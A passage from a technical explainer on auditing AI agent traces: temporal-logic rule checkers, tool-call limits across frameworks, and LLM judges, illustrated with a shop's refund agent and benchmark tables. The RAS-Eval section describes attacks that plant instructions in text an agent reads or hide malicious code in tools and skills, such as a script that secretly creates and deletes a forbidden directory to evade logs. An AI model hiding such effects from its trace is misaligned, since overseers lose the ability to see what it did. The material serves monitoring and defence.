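| Cost | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The total cost is 4. The alignment also shows that the scan came too late, the agent requested the refund twice, and it never checked. But three other alignments have the same cost. The program could move the email instead of the scan, or delete the first refund instead of the second, so a report that attributes an error to one event may reflect an arbitrary choice.

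Unlike a reference trajectory, the model can contain branches and loops. If it allowed the agent to repeat a refund request, the second request would add nothing to the total, which would be 3.

Elkoussy and Perez use a similar distance when they train a model, but compare each run with a single correct trace. They also allow replacements, which cost 1 if the tools differ and 0.5 if only the arguments differ. In their example, the correct trace calls `tool_a` and then `tool_b`. The agent calls `tool_a` with the wrong argument, adds a call to `tool_c`, and then calls `tool_b` correctly, so the distance is $0.5 + 1 + 0 = 1.5$. Allowing replacements reduces the distance for the five-event run above from 4 to 3, because the program can replace the second refund with a check. So distances are comparable only if the costs are the same.

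The costs also determine how much each fault counts. With equal costs, a missing scan counts the same as a missing plan, although the scan protects customers and the plan may be a formality. The shop could give a missing scan a higher cost.

### How well agents follow a prescribed order

AgentLTL, published in July 2026, includes one of the more detailed measurements of whether agents do steps in the right order. Elkoussy and Perez wrote 12 task templates that resemble common agent workflows. Two are mainly sequential, three process the items of a list, one has nested loops, one has several branches, and five combine such patterns. Each template has five levels of difficulty, and a correct run takes between 2 and 50 tool calls.

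The tools do integer arithmetic and most have meaningless names such as `tool_a`, so an agent can't guess the procedure from the names. The prompt states the steps. A program carries out each task to produce a correct trace, which also determines the rules for that task.

The rules fall into six groups, which Elkoussy and Perez call layers. The last column gives the lowest and highest pass rates among the seven models they tested.

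| Layer | What a rule tests | Weight | Pass rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching | the agent took the right branch and avoided the wrong one | 2.0 | 0.652–1.000 |
| Arguments from the prompt | the agent used the values given in the task | 1.5 | 0.741–1.000 |
| Global sequence | the required calls appear in the prescribed order | 4.0 | 0.111–0.686 |
| Pair order | one particular call comes before another | 3.0 | 0.144–0.805 |
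| Call counts | the agent called a tool the right number of times | 3.0 | 0.864–0.983 |
| Exact arguments | all arguments are right, including values computed from earlier results | 1.0 | 0.681–0.996 |

The compliance score is the weighted share of satisfied rules. If $G$ is the set of all rules for a task, $V$ the set of violated ones and $w_i$ the weight of rule $i$, the score is

$$C = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i \in V} w_i}{\sum_{i \in G} w_i}.$$

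One example has six rules with a total weight of 17. Two branching rules require calls to the first and last tools, and a pair-order rule requires the first tool to come before the last. Two other rules count calls, and a sequence rule requires the agent to process the numbers before adding them up. The sequence rule has a weight of 4, so an agent that broke only that rule would score $1 - 4/17 \approx 0.76$. The authors chose the weights and acknowledge that the choice strongly affects the score.

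Each model made six runs at every level of every template, which gives $12 \times 5 \times 6 = 360$ runs per model. In the baseline condition, the program scored the finished traces and blocked nothing. (Other conditions blocked calls during the run.)

| Model | Global sequence | Pair order | Call counts | Exact arguments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.686 | 0.805 | 0.889 | 0.944 | 0.874 |
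| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.622 | 0.762 | 0.983 | 0.996 | 0.909 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.450 | 0.603 | 0.932 | 0.957 | 0.831 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.292 | 0.489 | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.789 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.153 | 0.312 | 0.950 | 0.961 | 0.735 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.119 | 0.249 | 0.864 | 0.681 | 0.596 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.111 | 0.144 | 0.872 | 0.830 | 0.617 |

Global sequence was the weakest layer for every model. The call counts were usually right, so most failures came from agents making the required calls in the wrong order. A sequence rule is harder to pass than a count because one misplaced call can break it, but the pair-order rules, which compare only two calls at a time, failed nearly as often.

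It is less clear how much harm the wrong order did. Elkoussy and Perez think many of the failures come from agents that skipped steps or made calls in a single parallel batch when they were meant to run one after another. Batching is harmless if no call needs another's result. For example, an agent that must apply `tool_b` to 8, 2 and 46 can safely make all three calls at once.

Some of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's failures appear to have been of this harmless kind. It satisfied only 15% of the sequence rules but 96% of the rules on exact arguments, many of which depend on earlier results. A checker based on dependencies might have accepted many of these runs. The rules came from one correct trace per task, so they may also have rejected other orders that would have worked.

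Elkoussy and Perez used synthetic tools and leave open whether the same rates would hold with real ones. A real agent has to handle timeouts and ambiguous arguments, which should make order harder to keep. But a descriptive name like `scan_pii`, unlike `tool_a`, hints that the call belongs before the email, which could make order easier to keep. None of the seven models came from OpenAI or Anthropic.

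### Observing the environment at every step

A single tool call can have effects that the trace doesn't record, as with the script that emails 200 customers. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with RAS-Eval, a system that tests temporal rules on both the tool calls and the state of the agent's environment. In one example, an agent runs a script, `audit.py`, that secretly creates a forbidden directory, and a later step deletes it. The call looks harmless in the log and the final state is clean, so neither shows that the directory existed for part of the run.

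RAS-Eval checks the environment while the agent works, but only for facts the rules mention, such as whether a certain file exists, to limit overhead. It then works out which facts were true at each event and passes the resulting table to nuXmv, a program that tests systems against temporal formulas. Since nuXmv requires runs that never end, RAS-Eval adds a final state without events that repeats forever. This slightly changes the meaning of some formulas. For example, at the last event, "next, no email" is true in RAS-Eval but false in LTLf, where no next event exists.

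The benchmark has 200 ordinary tasks and 800 attacks. Half of the attacks place instructions in text that the agent reads. The others hide malicious code in a tool or a skill (a package of instructions and scripts that an agent can load). Fu and colleagues applied the rules to the same runs with less and less information about the environment. The table shows the share of runs in which the rules detected a successful attack.

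| Information available to the rules | All attacks | Code in a skill | Code in a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and the environment throughout the run | 93.8% | 94.5% | 100% |
| Tool calls and the final environment | 73.9% | 20.0% | 96.5% |
| Tool calls only | 47.0% | 7.0% | 0% |

For attacks through text, the tool calls alone were enough, and detection stayed at about 90%. For hidden code, they were nearly useless.

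The shop could use the same method for its "verify" step. If the harness read the payment ledger after each refund request, the trace would show whether entries 6 and 7 caused one payment or two, and the verdict would no longer depend on which check the agent chose. But the shop has to set this up before the run. Fu and colleagues can also recover missing observations by repeating the recorded calls in an isolated copy of the environment. The shop would need an isolated copy to do the same, since repeating `issue_refund` on the real payment system could pay the customer again.

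RAS-Eval's verdicts didn't change when the researchers shortened the traces or added misleading claims of success or failure. In 38.5% of runs, at least one of these edits changed an LLM judge's verdict on whether the agent had completed the task. RAS-Eval is designed to base its verdicts on the tool calls and the environment, which the edits didn't change, so the stability of its verdicts doesn't show that they were correct.

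Whether the verdicts were correct depends on the rules, which a language model wrote. It produced 956 rules for the ordinary tasks, and after spot checks the researchers revised 128 of them (13%), mainly because they were too strict. The spot checks may have missed other faulty rules. The researchers also had the model write rules for AgentDojo's tasks and compared the resulting verdicts with those of AgentDojo's own checking programs. The verdicts agreed in 95.2% of cases on whether an attack had succeeded, but in only 84.5% on whether the agent had completed its task. Some of the disagreements arose because a generated rule allowed only one of several acceptable ways to do the task.

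## Counting tool calls against a limit

The shop's third rule is "The agent may make at most 7 tool calls." The refund run contains eight, one of which timed out without returning a result, so the run broke the limit only if the timed-out call counts. The rule doesn't specify whether it does, and the sensible choice depends on why the shop wants a limit.

### Why companies set limits

Companies mostly use limits to stop endless loops, control costs and cap the number of outside effects, such as emails or refunds.

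Loops are a risk because the model usually decides when to stop. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects on GitHub for loops that could repeat without an effective limit. Their program reported 74, and manual review confirmed 68, in 47 projects. In one virtual assistant published by NVIDIA, if the model returns an empty reply, the program calls it again with a request for "a real output" and does not cap the number of attempts.

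Those 47 projects are less than 1% of the total. The true share could be higher, because the study left out agents that loop for reasons not visible in the code. But the researchers only read the code, so they can't say how often any of these loops ran out of control.

*Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding* (2026) measured runs of an agent that answers questions about videos. With Claude Opus 4.6, every run on five benchmarks finished. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the agent sometimes kept making tool calls that found nothing useful. On 217 loop-prone questions, 29 runs reached the cap of 125 steps (about 42 tool calls) without answering, and another three failed because of tool errors.

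When the harness warned the model that it had used 65% of the budget, all 217 runs gave an answer, accuracy rose from 35.0% to 43.8%, and the runs used about 12% less text. A cap alone only turns an endless run into a failed one, so the warning seems well worth adding. The rate of 29 in 217 is a poor guide to ordinary use, since the questions tended to cause loops.

### What counts as a call

The table applies five definitions to the refund run.

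| What the limit counts | Count | Verdict with a limit of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| every call the model requested | 8 | broken |
| calls that returned a result | 7 | kept |
| different calls, with exact repeats counted once | 7 | kept |
| state-changing calls | 3 | kept |
| replies from the model, if each contains one call or the final answer | 9 | broken |

To stop loops, the shop should count failed calls, because a typical loop is an agent repeating a failing request. To cap outside effects, it should count the timeout too, because the refund may have gone through. Counting just the paid calls makes sense only for controlling costs.

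Two of these definitions can apply to the same tool. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a failed search counts against the limit but isn't billed. The *Cancel a response* page of OpenAI's API reference describes a usage field that counts only billable searches and excludes actions such as opening a page. An auditor who used that field to check a limit on all web actions could easily miss a violation.

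Several other choices affect the count:

- **Automatic retries.** The harness may repeat a failed request without asking the model. If the model requests one refund and the harness sends it three times, a count of the model's requests understates how many refunds the shop may have paid.
- **Parallel calls.** Synaptic, a small open-source framework, counts three calls in one reply as three. A limit on replies would count them as one, so an agent with a limit of seven replies could make 70 calls.
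- **Sub-agents.** A limit on a sub-agent doesn't cover a loop around it, as Hou and colleagues point out. If a sub-agent may take 10 turns per request and the main agent calls it 50 times, it can take 500 turns without exceeding its limit.
- **Scripts.** A script that sends 200 emails is one tool call, so a limit on emails needs a count from the mail server.

Tools that run on the model provider's servers are harder to count. According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, the API runs these tools itself and returns both the call and its result, so a counter in the part of the shop's harness that runs tools would miss them. If the model requests one of these tools together with one of the shop's own, the server tool's call and result arrive in different responses. The harness also resends the earlier conversation with each new request, so a log of full requests contains the same call several times.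 Counting distinct call identifiers avoids counting a call twice.

Newer versions of Anthropic's search tool let Claude write code that runs searches and filters the results. Developers can have the API leave these searches out of its response, in which case any trace built from the response will lack them. If a turn spans several requests, searches that Claude's code ran in earlier requests don't count against the search limit. With a limit of 5, a turn of three requests could apparently include 15 searches.

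A limit also needs a scope, which defines the calls that are counted together. "At most one refund request per order" counts calls separately for each value of the order argument, and the refund run breaks this rule at entry 7. LangChain's *toolCallLimitMiddleware* distinguishes a run, which starts after the last human message, from a thread, which covers the whole conversation. If a customer writes "please continue", the run count resets to zero.

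Limits can also apply to a period of time. A sample in the *rate limiting* documentation for ai-tool-guard, a small open-source library, allows three record deletions per minute. A checker that counts by calendar minute would miss an agent making three deletions at 12:00:59 and three more at 12:01:00. Counting the deletions in the 60 seconds up to and including each one catches this, but requires reliable timestamps.

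### Counters and running totals

A program can enforce a limit of $k$ calls by adding 1 at each counted call and comparing the total with $k$. An automaton that does the same needs $k+2$ states: one accepting state for each count from 0 to $k$, and a rejecting state, "exceeded", which it never leaves. The shop's limit of 7 therefore needs nine states.

If every request counts, the automaton reaches state 7 at entry 7 of the refund run and "exceeded" at entry 8. If the timeout doesn't count, the automaton stays in state 5 at entry 6 and ends in state 7.

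With the stricter count, the excess call is `check_refund`, which the shop's second rule requires. A limit enforced during the run would have blocked this check and left two refund requests unverified. The shop could avoid this by exempting calls that only read data and setting a separate, higher limit on them to stop loops.

LTLf can also express a limit. For two calls of kind $a$, the formula is

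$$\neg\mathsf{F}(a \wedge \mathsf{X}\mathsf{F}(a \wedge \mathsf{X}\mathsf{F}\,a)),$$

which forbids a third. A limit of 7 needs eight nested copies of $a$, so few people would want to write or check it by hand. Combining limits also makes the automaton much larger. Five tools with a limit of 10 each need $5 \times 12 = 60$ states if the program tests each limit separately. A single automaton for all five needs a state for every combination of counts, plus one shared "exceeded" state, which makes $11^5 + 1 = 161{,}052$.

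*Arithmetic LTLf* avoids these problems by allowing formulas to compare numbers. The purchasing agent with a budget of $250 a day gets the rule

$$\mathsf{G}(\text{total} \le 250),$$

where "total" is the amount spent so far that day. The third purchase of $90 breaks this rule.

No program can determine the status of every unfinished run under every arithmetic rule. *Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces* (Felli, Montali and colleagues, 2022) shows that the problem is solvable if each comparison uses values from a single moment. A rule such as "no refund may be larger than the one before" doesn't meet this condition because it compares values from two moments. Budget rules can meet it by comparing the limit with the current running total, which already includes earlier usage.

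### When a limit is certainly broken

For an unfinished run, Winkler and colleagues distinguish four verdicts: permanently satisfied, satisfied for now, permanently violated, and violated for now. A required-step rule starts as violated for now, and the agent can still satisfy it by taking the step. A limit starts as satisfied for now and becomes permanently violated at the first excess call, because the count can't go down.

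A breach of a tool-call limit is detectable during the run, and a program can block the excess call before it executes. If such a program is in place, counting the calls afterwards only checks whether it worked, assuming the log isn't missing any calls.

Counting the completed tool calls in a trace is still worthwhile because it would reveal whether the agent exceeded its limit. In *Max_tool_calls being ignored*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports setting a limit of 5 and often seeing more than 100 completed web searches, though the report is unconfirmed.

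### Contracts with counters

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a checker that combines counters with temporal rules. Each rule is a *contract*, made up of an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee about the agent's behaviour. For example, the assumption could be that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and the guarantee that the agent refunds no more than the authorised amount. If the assumption fails, ContrAgent reports a problem with the surroundings rather than a violation by the agent.

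At each event, ContrAgent updates its counters and checks whether statements such as "at most two transfers so far" are true. The temporal formula uses only these true-or-false values, so the rule $\mathsf{G}(\text{Cnt}(\text{transfer}) \le 2)$ needs an automaton with just two states, and a limit of 2,000 would need no more. The same contract can be used to block calls during a run or to score a finished trace. ContrAgent leaves blocked calls out of the trace it monitors, so they don't count toward the limit.

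Xiao and colleagues tested live blocking on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with written procedures that sometimes forbid what the customer asks for. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and attempted 40 tasks in each of seven domains.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked | Median added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% | – |
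| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| A second LLM judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

ContrAgent did less well on recorded runs from 23 models, detecting about 75% of the unsafe runs. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to requirements their contracts didn't cover. False alarms were below 1% for 19 of the models. Rules about values and thresholds accounted for at least 74% of the detections for every model, but this doesn't show how well call limits work, since a threshold can also apply to an amount of money.

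In another test, ContrAgent scored 4,464 finished runs from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Claude 3.7 completed 25–60% of the tasks on all four attempts, depending on the domain, but it broke a rule at least once on every one of those tasks. This was mostly due to one rule, which forbids writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of tasks completed four times with no violation rose from zero to 59%, 26% and 19% in the three domains. Before reporting a total for violations, an auditor should check whether a single, perhaps harmless, behavior accounts for most of it.

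The other two tests concerned security and safety. In replayed AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o, ContrAgent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 47.7% to 11.1%, with almost no drop in the number of ordinary tasks completed. However, it identified legitimate recipients using the benchmark's reference solutions, and a company would rarely have such solutions. On R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records, it flagged 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of its warnings were correct.

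ContrAgent's counters are only as accurate as the events the agent framework reports. Two of the three authors also work at Sponsio Labs, whose software ContrAgent is derived from, so an independent test would be useful.

### Limits in common frameworks

The limits that developers can set in widely used software count different things. The table draws on the documentation pages already named and on two pages about agent toolkits, OpenAI's *Running agents* and Anthropic's *agent loop*.

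| Setting | What it counts | Scope | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, `max_tool_calls` | calls to OpenAI's built-in tools, all added together | one response | the API ignores further calls |
| OpenAI's agent toolkit, `max_turns` | passes through the loop, each with one call to the model | one run | an error, or a substitute answer from the developer's code |
| Anthropic's agent toolkit, `max_turns` | turns with tool calls, plus one for the final answer | one run | an error message and no final answer |
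| Anthropic's web search, `max_uses` | searches, including failed ones | one turn | an error instead of search results |
| LangChain's tool-call limit | calls to one tool or to all tools | one run or the whole conversation | one of three behaviours, chosen by the developer |

OpenAI's `max_tool_calls` wouldn't restrict the refund run if the shop wrote all the agent's tools itself, because the setting covers only built-in tools. Anthropic's documentation for `max_turns` is ambiguous, since another version of the page describes the setting as counting only turns with tool calls. With one call per turn, the refund run would need a limit of 8 under that description and 9 under the other, so the shop should test the setting before relying on it.

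A trace can be misleading when a limit blocks tool calls. By default, LangChain replaces each excess call with an error message and lets the agent continue. A trace could contain ten requests of which only seven were executed, and a checker that counted requests would report a violation even though the limit had worked. LangChain can also stop the run, in which case it adds messages for the blocked calls and for any other pending calls it skipped, then ends with an AI message giving the reason. A reader could mistake this last message for the agent's own account.

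OpenAI's toolkit lets developers leave the substitute answer out of the conversation history, so someone who reads only the history may not realise that the run was cut short. When Anthropic's search tool rejects a search, the API still returns the status code for success and puts the error inside the response, so the error would not appear in a log that keeps only status codes.

### What the number of calls leaves out

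A single permitted call, such as a refund for the wrong amount, could cost the shop thousands of dollars, while looking up 100 orders is probably harmless. Different limits for different tools help a little. The sample from ai-tool-guard allows 20 calls per minute by default but only three deletions. But a single deletion could remove the customer database, so the shop also needs rules about arguments, such as the amount of a refund or the number of records a deletion may affect.

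A tight limit may also encourage an agent to combine actions. If it can make only seven calls and has 200 customers to notify, it may write a script that sends all the emails at once. The call count goes down, but the customers receive just as many emails, and the trace contains less information about each one.

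## Language models as readers of traces

A program can check the shop's limit of seven tool calls from the recorded calls alone. The shop might add two more rules: the agent must get the customer's agreement before paying a refund, and its plan must cover everything the customer asked for. Tool names don't show whether the agent followed either rule. A person or a model has to read the conversation and the plan, because the customer may agree in words like "fine, do that" and the plan is free text.

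### Labelling facts that are written in prose

For most of the rules so far, simple code can label the steps. For example, it always labels a call to `issue_refund` as "refund". *Lean4Agent* (2026) describes a system that divides the work by difficulty. Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, settles the facts it can decide, Python code tests some others, and an LLM judge handles those defined only in words. A company with many similar texts to label could also train a classifier, a model that sorts texts into fixed categories.

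The labeller often needs to see earlier events as well as the current one. A customer's "yes" counts as agreement to a refund only if the agent had just proposed a refund rather than store credit. Alamdari and colleagues therefore define a labelling function that takes the whole history up to an event and returns the set of facts that are now true.

The facts also need definitions, because it isn't obvious whether "OK, whatever" is agreement, or whether the agreement still holds if the agent then changes the amount. The shop should probably have two people label the same conversations first. If they often disagree, the definition needs to be clearer before anyone can measure a model's accuracy.

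### Judging the trace or only labelling it

An LLM judge gives the verdict itself. In the alternative design, the model only labels events, and a formal checker works out the verdict from the labels. For the new refund rule, the model would answer one question about each customer message, whether it agrees to the refund, and the checker would test

$$\neg\text{refund}\ \mathsf{W}\ \text{agreed}.$$

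Anyone who disputes the verdict can look up the label it depends on. An LLM judge can also give reasons, but they may not reflect how it reached its decision.

*FormalJudge* describes another system that divides the work in this way. Language models break a requirement into small constraints, and two verification programs, Dafny and Z3, check whether the agent met them. The reported improvement over LLM judges averages 16.6% across three benchmarks. The mathematical guarantees claimed in the abstract can't cover whether the model wrote the right constraints.

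### How TRAC works

The most detailed comparison of the two designs comes from Alamdari and colleagues' system TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance). It checks a rule in linear temporal logic as follows:

1. After each event, the labeller reads the history and returns the facts that are now true.
2. The program rewrites the formula by progression into what the remaining events must satisfy.
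3. If the formula has changed, the program saves the event, its labels and the new formula as evidence.
4. If the formula has become "false", the verdict is "violated". If it has become "true", the verdict is "satisfied". Otherwise the verdict is "neither yet".

The auditing experiments used a variant that goes back to the original formula after each "violated" or "satisfied" verdict, so it can find several violations in one trace.

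Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC is *sound* if the labeller never assigns a false fact and never misses a relevant one. Under that condition, TRAC reports "violated" only when no continuation of the run could satisfy the rule, and "satisfied" only when no continuation could violate it. The proof uses the fact that a run satisfies a formula if and only if the rest of the run satisfies the rewritten formula, so if the rewritten formula is "false", nothing that follows can satisfy it. In rare cases, TRAC reports "neither yet" although the outcome is already settled, because the formula hasn't simplified to "true" or "false".

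The verdict "neither yet" is a problem for audits of finished runs because TRAC uses the version of the logic in which a run never ends. For example, one rule might be that a check must follow every refund. If the refund run had stopped at entry 7, with no check, TRAC would report "neither yet" because a check could still come. It would report the same for the full run because a later refund could still go unchecked. An auditor needs the finite-trace version of progression to tell these two runs apart. The problem did not arise in the experiments because each rule breaks at a particular event, such as when a four-step deadline passes.

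### Small labellers against large judges

The researchers had several LLM agents produce logs in three simulated environments and then compared auditing methods over 40 runs. The table includes the accuracy of the six models they tried as labellers.

| Environment | Task | Rules | Accuracy of Qwen-7B, the smallest labeller | Accuracy of the five larger labellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPC-Trucks | deliver 20 packages with one truck | 27 | 0.77 | 0.78–0.79 |
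| TextWorld | prepare a meal | 4 | 0.87 | 0.98–0.99 |
| ScienceWorld | measure a temperature | 5 | 0.98 | 0.98–0.99 |

Typical rules required delivering package 3 before package 2, or examining an item right after taking it. One group of judges received only the log and the rules in English. A second group also received examples of compliance and violation, and a third received those examples plus the correct labels for every step. The measure was the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$.

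Alamdari and colleagues give the F1 scores only in a chart. TRAC with an LLM labeller scored highest in all three environments, and even with small labellers it beat the largest judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Giving judges the correct labels didn't reliably help, which suggests that their main difficulty was combining facts over time.

The comparison favours TRAC in two ways. The correct answers came from TRAC's own checker with perfect labels, so a judge that read an English rule slightly differently was marked wrong. The judges also had to apply up to 27 rules to a whole log at once, while the labeller answered small questions about single actions. A judge that handled one rule at a time might have done better, at a higher cost.

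All six models had almost the same labelling accuracy in IPC-Trucks, which is odd. If the difficulty were understanding the text, the larger models should have done better. Perhaps some facts, such as whether a loading area is free, depend on earlier actions that the labeller's question didn't include.

### Gaps of up to 1,000 steps

To test reasoning about time separately, the researchers generated artificial traces in which labelling is trivial. Each step is a sentence about things such as a red oval, the number 19 and a deer. The model has to determine whether the whole trace satisfies a rule. The simple rule, $\mathsf{F}(A \wedge \mathsf{X}\mathsf{F}\,B)$, requires event $A$ and, at some later step, event $B$. The complex rule branches into 16 acceptable sequences that all end in the same event. Half of the traces satisfied the rule, so guessing would be right half the time.

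| What increased | Simple rule | Complex rule |
|---|---|---|
| the gap between the events, from 1 to 1,000 steps | smaller models got worse from a gap of about 10 and fell to nearly random; frontier models stayed accurate | frontier models got worse as well; smaller models fell to random |
| the number of rules, from 1 to 20 | accuracy fell, notably for smaller models | frontier models got worse as well |
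| the number of facts per step | smaller models got worse; frontier models stayed accurate | frontier models got worse as well |

The frontier models could judge order in a long trace when the rule was as simple as "a scan, then later an email". Wording the rule more precisely or adding its formula didn't reliably improve accuracy.

The models in these tests had to answer without tools. A judge that can run code could write a short script to search the trace, which would in effect turn it into the other design. The newest models named in the paper are GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so current ones may handle harder rules.

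### How labelling errors affect the verdict

TRAC's soundness depends on perfect labels, and even a good labeller makes mistakes. Suppose a verdict depends on 40 labels, each correct 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are correct is

$$0.99^{40} \approx 0.67.$$

The labels used for the verdict are therefore all correct in only about 67% of traces. Raising this to 99% would require a labeller that makes about one mistake in 4,000 labels.

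A wrong label doesn't always lead to a wrong verdict. The table shows how often it does for two simple rules in a 40-message conversation.

| Rule | What happened | Wrong verdict | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer agrees at least once. | no agreement | pass | 33% |
| The customer agrees at least once. | one agreement | fail | 0.7% |
| The agent never promises a discount. | no promise | fail | 33% |
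| The agent never promises a discount. | one promise | pass | 0.7% |

If nobody agreed, a single false label is enough to produce a pass. If the customer agreed once, the check wrongly fails only if the labeller misses that message and makes no mistake on the other 39, which has a probability of $0.01 \times 0.99^{39} \approx 0.007$. Labelling errors therefore mostly let violations through when a step is required and mostly cause false alarms when it is prohibited.

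It is doubtful that a model's labeling errors are independent. A model that misreads "sure, why not" as sarcasm will probably do so every time, so its errors would be concentrated in certain conversations, and asking it again wouldn't help. In IPC-Trucks, where labeling accuracy was 0.78, 40 independent labels would almost never all be correct, yet TRAC still beat the judges. Presumably, many of the wrong labels didn't affect a verdict.

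The simplest remedy is to ask the model for fewer labels. In the refund run, code can label all the tool calls. If the shop's new rules need a model for only three labels, the model gets all three right about 97% of the time at the same per-label accuracy.

### Planted faults in office procedures

In *ContractEval*, Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested judges on procedures closer to the shop's, such as customer service, order fulfilment and patient intake. They used 10 written procedures, each with 20 requests and 20 correct runs. They made six faulty copies of each correct run, which gave 1,400 cases including the 200 originals. Each copy has one fault: a missing step, a wrong branch, two steps in the wrong order, an extra action, a broken general requirement such as privacy, or an output in the wrong form.

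Their own method, ContractEval, compares two graphs. One contains the steps that the procedure requires for the request, with arrows showing the required order, and leaves out branches that don't apply. The other contains the steps found in the trace. A program matches steps between the graphs. It counts a required step as missing if it has no match, and two steps as out of order if their order in the trace contradicts an arrow.

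In the table, detection is the share of all 1,400 cases that a method correctly classified as faulty or correct.

| Method | Detection | Faulty runs missed | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judges that see only the output, average of four models | 0.495 | 58.4% | 2.6% |
| LLM judges that see the trace, average of four models | 0.570 | 49.4% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5.4 as a judge that sees the trace | 0.751 | 29.0% | 0% |
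| ContractEval, both graphs audited | 1.000 | 0% | 0% |
| ContractEval, GPT-4o extracts the observed steps | 1.000 | 0% | 0% |
| ContractEval, GPT-5.4 extracts the observed steps | 0.982 | 0% | 12.5% |
| ContractEval, Qwen3-32B extracts the observed steps | 0.986 | 0% | 10.0% |
| ContractEval, Qwen2.5-7B extracts the observed steps | 0.944 | 0% | 39.5% |

Detection is a poor summary because 1,200 of the 1,400 cases are faulty. A program that flagged every run would score 0.857, well above the judges. The last two columns are more informative.

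As a judge, GPT-5.4 caught every wrong branch but accepted 150 of the 200 runs with a missing step and 186 of the 200 with steps in the wrong order. Missing and misordered steps are the faults that required-step and order rules are meant to find. Giving it the graph of required steps hardly changed these numbers, to 157 and 185.

The perfect score with audited graphs is weak evidence of how well the program would work in real use. Singh and colleagues planted faults by changing the steps, and the program looks for differences in the steps, so it should find them all. They present this result only as a check that their measures work.

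In the more relevant rows, those with extracted steps, no faulty run passed, but three of the four models caused false alarms. If 5% of the shop's runs were faulty, ContractEval with GPT-5.4 would flag all 50 faulty runs in 1,000, along with about 119 good ones. It classed all its false alarms in the experiment as missing steps. The older GPT-4o caused no false alarms, so a company shouldn't assume that its newest model is its best labeller. But GPT-4o was worse at identifying extra actions, and labelled only 41.5% of them correctly.

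People still had to prepare the graphs of required steps. When GPT-5.4 tried to build a graph from a procedure's full text, it recovered only 55% of the steps and 31% of the arrows. The researchers checked their own graphs, and only two of the ten procedures had a second check. Each faulty run had exactly one fault, whereas an agent in real use may make several mistakes and repair some of them.

### Faults that nobody wrote a rule for

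The main advantage of an LLM judge is that it can apply a rule nobody has managed to define precisely, such as "treat upset customers with patience". It may also find unexpected problems, whereas a formal checker can only find violations of the rules it has.

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted 300 faults in copies of correct runs from a simulated refund desk, 50 of each of six kinds. In one kind, the agent looked up the order a second time when it should have read the refund policy. A checker with eight rules missed all 50 of these because none of its rules covered the sequence. An LLM judge built on Qwen2.5-14B and instructed to check each step caught all 50.

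Mohammadi then wrote a rule that required the exact sequence. The rule also caught all 50 and raised no false alarms on the correct runs. But it flagged 27 of 47 runs from a real LLM agent, all of which the original checker had passed. The judge needed no such rule and raised no false alarms on the 100 correct runs in the main test.

The same judge caught only 9 of 50 faults of another kind, in which the agent's reply to the customer contained an invented promise. Most of those 9 involved the same one of the four promises used. A smaller judge, built on an 8-billion-parameter model, flagged 99% of the faults but also all 100 correct runs, so it did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones.

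This last problem can be harder to spot. Mohammadi also tested a judge that saw only the customer's request and the agent's reply. For four kinds of fault the reply was identical to the one in the correct run, so this judge couldn't possibly detect them. It still flagged 34% to 76% of them, depending on the kind, because it flagged the corresponding correct runs just as often. Mohammadi therefore recommends reporting the difference

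$$\Delta = (\text{share of faulty runs flagged}) - (\text{share of their correct originals flagged}),$$

which was zero here. The shop could do the same by deleting the scan from copies of good traces and comparing how often its judge flags the copies and the originals.

The refund desk's results are hard to reconcile with ContractEval's. At the refund desk, a modest model caught every refund paid without an eligibility check, while in ContractEval, GPT-5.4 accepted three-quarters of the runs with a missing step. Every correct refund run follows the same six-step script, whereas Singh and colleagues' requests require about ten steps on average and up to 16. The prompts also differed, and an instruction to check every step may matter a lot. Either result could be a poor guide to how a judge would do on the shop's own traces.

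### Agent GPA: several judges with narrow questions

In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) improved LLM judging by dividing it among separate judges. GPA stands for goal, plan and action. The judges check whether the agent achieved the goal, made a good plan, followed the plan, chose suitable tools, called them correctly, reasoned consistently and avoided wasted effort. Each judge's prompt describes the agent and includes one or two labelled examples. All the judges ran on Claude Sonnet 4.

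The main test used 59 traces of agents doing research on the web, in which experts had marked 281 errors.

| | Errors found | Errors found and located |
|---|---|---|
| Agent GPA | 267 (95%) | 241 (86%) |
| A single general judge, best result | 154 (55%) | 138 (49%) |

Telling the single judge how the agent worked barely changed how many errors it found, so the split into narrow questions probably explains much of the gain. But an error counted as found if any judge reported it, which gave several judges more chances than one to find errors, and also to raise false alarms. Precision ranged from 0.88 for the judge of tool calls to 0.37 for the judge of plan quality. The true values are probably higher, because some of the supposed false alarms were real errors the experts had overlooked. This also supports the claim that judges can find problems nobody expected.

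The 95% figure depends on who decides whether a judge's comment matches a marked error. In the main test, people decided. When Jia and colleagues kept the same prompts but used an automatic grader, the share of errors found by the tool-call judge fell from 96.9% to 78.6%.

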